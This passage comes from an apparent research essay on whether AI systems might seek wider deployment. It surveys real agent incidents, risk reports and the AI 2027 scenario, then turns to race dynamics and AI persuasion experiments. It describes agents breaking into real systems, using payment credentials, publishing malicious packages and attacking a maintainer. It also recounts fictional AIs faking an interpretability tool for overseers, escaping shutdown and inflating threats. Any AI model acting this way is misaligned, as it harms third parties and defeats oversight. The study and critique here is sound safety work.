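The agent might instead have believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated versions of the challenge. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. These results suggest that the belief that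 nobody real was involved was often held for convenience, so it excuses the attacks less than a sincere belief would.

### Getting money and accounts to finish a task

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. In July, Anthropic treated three of these incidents as closer to operational failures. It later revised this view and faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for pursuing the task recklessly.

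The Mythos 5 incident is the most relevant to acquiring resources. The model needed an email address to open an account on a public software repository, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When this failed, it found a free email service, opened the account and published a malicious package that 15 systems installed.

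As with Omohundro's chess robot, the money was only a means to the assigned goal. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the task or tried to coordinate with other agents. This finding fits overzealousness well and counts against a stable aim, though finding no evidence of hidden goals is weaker than having evidence that there were none.

Anthropic also checked whether the model acted only because it believed that the internet was simulated. Researchers replayed the incident from various points and changed what the model saw. When it saw signs that the environment was probably real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, which suggests that the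 original model's pursuit of its task biased its judgement.

This looks like a learned habit on top of overzealousness. Anthropic mentions a milder example from another model, Claude Fable 5, which found justifications for fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical. A tendency to reason towards whatever lets the work continue could also affect advice. An agent that would do its job better with more access might sincerely conclude, by the same kind of reasoning, that it should have more.

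AISI found that one agent in the incident had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. This is a small real example of the kind of spread between copies that Redwood Research worried about, although the agents shared a way to solve the challenge rather than a long-term goal.

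In another real incident, which Lynch and colleagues recount, an agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack to pressure him into reversing the decision. The agent was trying to influence someone who controlled access, but it demanded only approval for one piece of code. Persistence with a task explains the attack at least as well as a wish for a bigger role.

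Newer models do better in some of these tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they could tell they were being tested. But in September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

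### Low risk, mainly because of limited ability

Developers and outside evaluators have tried to use such findings to estimate the overall risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, partly because the models weren't very capable. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal.

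METR then ran a pilot study of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR considered whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, in which they would run without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very robust.

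By August the models were more capable, and the case for low risk had become more elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that their known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways these conclusions could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

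METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

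The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made the reviewers think less of Anthropic's monitoring.

The reassurance rests on the models' limited ability, so it won't carry over to the more capable models that companies are working hard to build. Good evidence that the models had no dangerous aims might have carried over to similar models trained in the same way, but METR didn't find such evidence. Limited ability also offers less protection against a slow increase in influence than against a catastrophic attack, because a model doesn't need exceptional hacking skills to recommend itself for another job.

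### How little of this concerns wider deployment

Few of these studies directly address whether a model would seek wider deployment. The shutdown tests concern survival, and the cybersecurity incidents concern getting resources for a task. The grading experiment comes closest, because the models tried to influence what later AI systems would be like, but their aim was to preserve certain values rather than to get more work or authority.

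Evaluators have mostly focused on sabotage and break-ins rather than gradual gains in influence, with good reason, since sabotage and break-ins can do immediate damage. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, for example, describes simulations of models at work inside AI companies. METR's study of four companies left out what it called indirect undermining of human control, as URIBurner points out, and this would probably include a model gradually gaining influence through its advice. Experiments on models' bias in favour of AI are more relevant, but a model could favour AI in general without seeking anything for itself. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control at all.

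The grading experiment suggests how to design a better test. Researchers could give a model records of its own performance and a rival's, and ask which should handle a firm's payroll. In one version, the firm would give the job to the system the model recommended. In a second, it would give the job to the system the model didn't recommend, and in a third, the recommendation would have no effect. The records would be the same each time, so the honest answer would be too. A model with a habit of praising itself would recommend itself equally often in all three versions. A model that was trying to get the job would recommend itself more often when that would get it the job. Repeating the test with jobs that wouldn't lead to wider access or influence could help to distinguish a deployment-seeker from a schemer.

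## How rivalry between states could be used to justify wider deployment

An AI system that wanted a wider role would have to give people a reason to grant it. It could use the race argument, which many people in government and industry already accept. According to this argument, a country or company must deploy AI faster because a rival will if it doesn't. This makes caution look dangerous, which helps anyone who wants less caution. People came up with the argument without help from AI, and they often make it in good faith.

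### The argument in *AI 2027*

The fullest account of how this might happen is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It describes month by month how AI might develop while a leading American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings and present the whole scenario as a forecast, not as advice.

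In the story, people make the race argument first. By August 2027, Chinese spies have stolen one of OpenBrain's models, and the White House believes the United States will lose catastrophically to China unless it keeps developing more capable AI. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. It seems to be sabotaging some of the safety research, and probes of its internal activity suggest it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires. The safety team wants to stop using it until they know more, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company.

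Up to this point, no AI system has needed to mention China. Agent-4 stays in use because of an argument that humans made.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop and what would make it more trusting, and arranges for only the reassuring kind to appear. It builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. It also shows the committee what it could do with more autonomy, including untraceable cyberattacks on China and a decisive victory in the arms race. The committee agrees to give it more autonomy. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that the committee isn't hard to persuade, because it had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and China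 was only a few months behind.

By now DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" Earlier, the reason not to pause was that the lead was narrow, and now it is that the lead is slightly wider. An argument that opposes a pause whether the lead is narrow or wide is very useful to a system that wants to avoid one.

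In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 convinces the US military by mid-2028 that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that weapons able to resist all of this will be ready within a few months. Commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment. The Chinese systems make the same case in Beijing, and the two militaries arm against each other, even though the American and Chinese systems have already agreed to support each other's interests against the humans.

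The story is not evidence that a real AI system would behave this way, because the writers chose the events and decided how capable Agent-5 would be. They compare predicting such a system's strategy to predicting the moves of a chess player much better than you. The story is useful mainly because it is specific enough for readers to dispute its details.

### What critics dispute and what the forecasters revised

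Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* calls the leaders' behaviour "extremely unrealistic". The reviewer argues that great powers want a stable balance, and that the prospect of AI undermining nuclear deterrence would frighten both governments. Nobody would be jubilant like the committee in the story, and each side would want ways to verify what the other could do. The reviewer also points out that an all-or-nothing arms race rests on the assumptions that a small lead in AI would grow into an enormous one, and that this would give one country a decisive advantage over all others. The reviewer doubts both, but concedes that the mere perception of such an advantage might be enough to start a race. If so, an AI adviser could help start one by exaggerating a rival's lead, even if the rival had no decisive advantage.

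Saffron Huang, an Anthropic researcher quoted in the review, thinks that telling the story makes its frightening outcomes more likely by making them seem unavoidable.

The forecasters have changed their dates several times. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI across the board, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025, they pushed back their forecast for fully automated coding by a year and a half. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

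The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, there will be an AI system in 2027 that a company would choose over its entire human research staff. The reviewer's doubts about speed therefore look weaker than they did in 2025, but these revisions concern only the pace of the technology and don't address the doubts about how leaders would behave.

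Kokotajlo has also admitted a flaw in the plot, which is that Agent-4 accepts its shutdown without a fight in the ending where the committee decides to slow down. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a version in which it resists. The White House knows that shutting down Agent-4 could mean losing to China, but does so anyway because it believes neither country would win if the US raced ahead with a misaligned system. Agent-4 escapes and contacts the leaders of several dozen other countries. It tells them that the US shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and that countries that turn it away will fall behind those that don't. More than a dozen governments start to use it.

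In this version, the race argument fails with the two leading powers, which have good AI systems of their own, but succeeds with countries that don't. That seems right as a general rule, because a government is more likely to take a risk on a suspect system if it fears falling behind and has no alternative.

### How a warning can tip a decision

Suppose a state has to decide whether to put an AI system that it doesn't fully trust in charge of part of its defences. Deploying the system costs 4, which stands for the expected harm from accidents and misbehaviour. Holding back costs 10 if the rival deploys such a system, and nothing if the rival also holds back. (The numbers are invented.) If p is the chance that the rival deploys, holding back costs 10p on average, so deploying is the better choice when

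10p > 4

which means that p is above 40 percent.

If the state puts the chance that its rival is about to act at 30 percent, it expects to lose 3 by holding back, and it holds back. At 50 percent, it expects to lose 5, and it deploys. An adviser that wants to be deployed therefore only has to raise the state's estimate from 30 percent to 50 percent, and nobody can check that estimate precisely. It doesn't have to prove that the rival is about to act, or claim that it is itself perfectly safe. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI systems are persuasive enough to do this.

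The adviser could also persuade the state that deployment is less risky. If the state came to believe the risk was 2 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 20 percent, and the state would deploy without changing its view of the rival.

Suppose the rival faces the same possible losses and also has an AI adviser. At first each state puts the chance that the other will deploy at 30 percent, so both hold back and neither loses anything. Then each adviser raises its state's estimate to 50 percent, so both deploy and both lose 4. The warnings were wrong when the advisers gave them, because both states were going to hold back, but they came true because both governments believed them. Neither state now has reason to withdraw alone, since it would lose 10 instead of 4. The advisers didn't have to communicate or share a goal, so this could happen without the secret agreement in *AI 2027*.

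All this assumes that a state would prefer to hold back if it were sure its rival would too. Many people who make the race argument would disagree, because they think getting ahead is valuable in itself. Suppose being the only state to deploy brings a benefit of 5. Deploying then leaves the state better off by 1 than holding back would, even if the rival holds back. Deploying is also still the better choice if the rival deploys, so the state will deploy whatever it believes about the rival, and the adviser's warning makes no difference. An AI system therefore has most to gain from the race argument when governments are reluctant to race.

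### Close races and hostile rivals

A competitor may be deciding how careful to be rather than whether to deploy an AI system. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a mathematical model of this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

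Suppose there are two teams and both know how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ (delta) and chooses a safety level of s. If the other team lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. It could instead overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. So the leader can stay ahead only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.5. If enmity rises to 1, the leader can afford only 0.2, and the chance of disaster goes from 50 to 80 percent, although neither team has become any more or less capable. An adviser could make this race more dangerous just by making the teams more hostile, without misreporting a single fact about what either can build.

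Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one in two. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster is about two in three. The danger rises because a team that knows it is barely ahead gives up nearly all its caution, while teams that don't know how close the race is keep some.

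In the deployment example, by contrast, accurate information about a rival's intentions helps, because a state that learns its rival is holding back will hold back too. But news that a rival is close behind can make states race more recklessly, even when it's true. The committee in *AI 2027* knew how many months behind DeepCent was but knew much less about what China would agree to.

The model is very simple. Its teams can't negotiate, inspect each other or share the prize, whereas real governments can do all three, so it only describes how pressure affects competitors who have already decided to race.

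### The missile gap and Cortés

Governments have acted on inflated threats before, without any AI involved. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American politicians, journalists and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap" because they believed the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, with the help of photographs from new spy satellites, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The true figure was about four, fewer than the United States had.

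The Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles if the threat was real, had given some of the highest estimates. Its officers may well have been sincere, since people can drift towards estimates that suit them when evidence is thin, without lying. An AI system that had learned to reason towards convenient conclusions, as Anthropic found some of its models had, might make the same kind of error. The correction also came too late to change much. Kennedy's government went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The false alarm was only one of many causes of that build-up, so the missile gap is at best a partial example of a self-fulfilling warning.

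The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows how an outsider can use a real rivalry. In *AI 2027*, defence officials worry that a rogue AI might ally with a foreign adversary, as Hernán Cortés allied with the Aztecs' enemies. They are less worried about what it could do alone. Cortés landed in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, the following year, but he had the support of Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with them for decades, and of other cities that resented their rule. In 1521, he destroyed Tenochtitlan with an army of mostly local people.

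Agent-4 follows much the same plan in the AI Futures Project's story when it offers its services to governments that fear the United States. The comparison is loose, though. Smallpox killed a large part of Tenochtitlan's population before the final siege, and nothing comparable would help an AI system. The Tlaxcalans were also using Cortés for their own purposes, and the Spanish crown rewarded them with privileges that other peoples didn't get, but they still ended up under Spanish rule. Their alliance made sense as a move against the Aztecs, and their mistake, if they made one, was paying too little attention to what the Spanish would want afterwards.

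### What models do in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how language models behave when they act for states. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even in scenarios that began without any conflict. The models tended to build up their forces in response to one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

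*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and AI models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated such teams. The models' choices were often similar to the experts' overall, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them considerably.

Newer models don't seem to have become more cautious in this respect. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield. Threats provoked counter-threats more often than concessions. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though models sometimes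 reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. That result is a little worrying for any government that consults a model about a race with a rival, since a race is a kind of deadline.

A model's foreign-policy advice may also depend on which country is asking. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. The models differed a lot in how readily they recommended escalation, and they often gave China and Russia less aggressive advice than they gave the United States and Britain. Two rivals that consulted the same model about the same crisis might therefore get different answers.

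These results make it plausible that AI advisers could worsen a rivalry by accident. They are much weaker evidence about influence-seeking, because the games never offered a model more access or more responsibility. The models may also have been role-playing, and a model that escalates in a game with a winner and a loser could give a real ministry quite different advice.

The payroll test proposed earlier could be adapted to this question. A model would estimate, from a fixed file of intelligence, how likely a rival is to deploy a new system. In one version of the test, a high estimate would lead to the model being deployed more widely, and in the other it would lead to more human analysts being hired. If the model's estimates were higher in the first version, it would be inflating the threat for its own benefit.

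### Reasons to doubt that the argument would work

The adviser's warning may be true. If the rival is about to deploy, a state that ignores the warning because its adviser stands to gain will lose 10 instead of 4. It would be foolish to dismiss every warning from an interested party, and governments already listen to such parties, including generals and arms manufacturers.

Even when a warning is true, deploying the adviser more widely is only one possible response. News of Chinese drone swarms is a reason to build defences against drones, but not by itself a reason to remove human approval from decisions or give the job to the system that delivered the news. Agent-5 reports the threat and proposes the remedy, and the commanders accept both. They could instead have asked one system to assess the threat and had people, or a competitor's system, propose the response.

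A government can also discount an adviser's warnings. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival will deploy. An honest adviser would issue a warning 80 percent of the time if the rival were about to deploy, and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. If the state knows its adviser is honest, a warning raises its estimate to 63 percent, and it deploys. But if it thinks there is an even chance that the adviser would issue a warning no matter what, the same warning raises its estimate to only 39 percent, just under its threshold for deploying. Moderate suspicion is therefore enough to protect this state from a self-serving adviser, but it also makes the state slower to believe an honest one.

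The state would do better to find out for itself what its rival is going to do. At an estimate of 50 percent, it deploys and loses 4. If it could learn the rival's plans from a reliable inspection, it would lose 4 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 2. Spy satellites gave the United States this kind of check on the missile gap. The check is less independent if AI systems also sort the satellite pictures and summarise the intercepted messages. An adviser that chose which evidence officials saw could influence their estimate without exaggerating anything.

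Another objection is that people already race without any urging from AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. If most decision-makers already believe they must race, an AI system adds little by agreeing with them.

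This is a good reason not to blame AI advisers for most racing, but they could still sway a close decision. In *AI 2027*, a single changed vote would have left the committee tied. The popularity of the race argument also makes a self-serving system harder to detect, because a model that made the argument might just be repeating what it had read.

Rivalry can also keep a foreign AI system out, even one that presents itself as a friend, because it makes states suspicious of each other's technology. In the AI Futures Project's story, the United States and its closest allies impose trade restrictions on any country that hosts Agent-4, and the US offers a share of its computing power to countries that let American inspectors check their data centres.

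However, that suspicion mostly helps domestic systems, because a government that distrusts foreign AI has fewer alternatives to its own. It can also undermine attempts to slow down. When Anthropic proposed a joint, verified pause by laboratories in several countries, an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treated the proposal as part of a long-term strategy to position the company. In the deployment example, such suspicion would keep both states from going back to paying nothing, because each would have to believe the other's offer to hold back.

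### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, a leading company, slowed down despite the competition. This was in some ways unlikely, because Anthropic has always relied on a version of the race argument. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it describes its work as a calculated bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but he also called building it too fast reckless.

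Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is a lot in this race, where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Hugo Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment.

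Amodei's reply to the concern about China, as summarised in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. In the deployment example, this amounts to accepting the reasoning but disputing one of the numbers. If holding back while the rival goes ahead brings a loss of only 3 rather than 10, then deploying, which brings a loss of 4, is never worthwhile, and a warning about the rival's plans cannot justify it.

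The delay is a modest example of restraint. Anthropic's existing models stayed available, and its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay also concerned the training of a future model, so we can't infer from it whether a government would withdraw a system that its officials already used every day.

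The race argument still limited what Anthropic would do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, as slowly as possible without losing. Officials would have to judge whether China was determined to race, and by then they would probably be asking an AI system for advice.

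## How well AI systems persuade people

An official who asks an AI system for advice can ignore it, so a warning about a rival helps the system only if the official believes it. Five sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026, with more than 110,000 participants in total, measured how much AI systems can change people's opinions. In all of them, researchers told the model what to argue for, so the results are evidence of how well models can persuade people, but not of whether they would try to without being told to.

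Persuasion, in the strict sense, means changing people's beliefs or actions by giving them reasons or information they can inspect. Manipulation changes them by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) notes that people often confuse the two. Most experiments can't fully separate them, because a ten-point shift looks the same whether a sound reason or an invented statistic caused it.

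### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as one supporting a change in tax policy, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant either to talk with an AI that argues for the statement or to join a control group, which has a neutral chat or none at all. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the AI group now averages 60 and the control group 50, the AI's effect is 10 percentage points (pp). Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so the conversation is the likely cause of the difference.

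An average effect of 10 pp could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Some studies instead report the share of people who support a policy, which can change by more than the average rating. Others report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread.

*Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from AISI, explains that researchers have to test persuasion on people because the effect of an argument depends on who hears it, what they already thought and the setting. Having another model score how persuasive a text looks would be cheaper, but it isn't enough.

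### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest of these projects is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent.

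Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added 1.59 percentage points to the persuasive effect, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining were 3.5 points apart, so this later training can matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power.

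Personalization increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average, and never by more than 1 point. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party. The result may not apply to an AI adviser that had worked with an official for a year, because it would have far more information about the official, including which arguments had succeeded before.

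The researchers told the models to use one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was to provide a lot of information and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

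That advice doesn't suit every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and used the same fact-heavy instruction in their first experiment. The instruction slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, but cut GPT-4.1's effect, measured as the share of people it won over, from 17 to 13 points. Every model they compared with campaign advertisements was more persuasive than the advertisements. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, the AI conversations raised support by 20 points and a video of a human advocate raised it by 14. The video lasted a minute at most, so part of the AI's lead may come from having more time.

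Telling the models to rely on facts also made them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, against 78 percent with other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. A model that produces a great many claims may run out of accurate ones.

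The researchers estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would give a persuasive effect of 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

### Training a model to persuade

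The reward models described earlier predict which answers human raters will like. Hackenburg and colleagues built one that predicts changes of opinion. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, using records of each person's opinion before and afterwards, to predict from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion would move. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

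A calculation shows why this works. Suppose the effects of possible replies on a person follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 12 replies would then move the person about 1.6 points more than the average reply. The reward model can't reliably pick the best one because it can only predict the effects. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real effects, the reply it picks is about 0.8 points more persuasive than average. If the replies are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the gain falls to about 0.16 points. The standard deviations and the correlation are invented for illustration.

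Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open models, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. The researchers suspect that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The method raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 points, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

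The reward model also led the open models to make more claims, and slightly fewer accurate ones, though nobody had asked for either. A company could create similar pressure to persuade without intending to, for example by rewarding an AI adviser whenever clients accepted its recommendation.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

A campaign video is fairly easy to beat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of stronger human persuaders, over 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. One group was the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A third was professional canvassers, who had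 typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

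No individual human did reliably better than the AI average. AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

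For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about 1 percentage point was too small to distinguish from chance.

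The researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and participants felt they had learned less. The AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much it can say, not from any special insight into people.

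The number of facts can't be the whole explanation, though. In the study, the coached debaters made about five checkable claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI, but were just as persuasive. Each of their claims must have been more persuasive on average, or they must have persuaded people in other ways. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

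Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who takes a more optimistic view of these results. He argues that if facts change people's minds, that is good news for human reasonableness. This is less reassuring if people can't tell which claims are true. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

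Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable.

### Persuading people of things that are false

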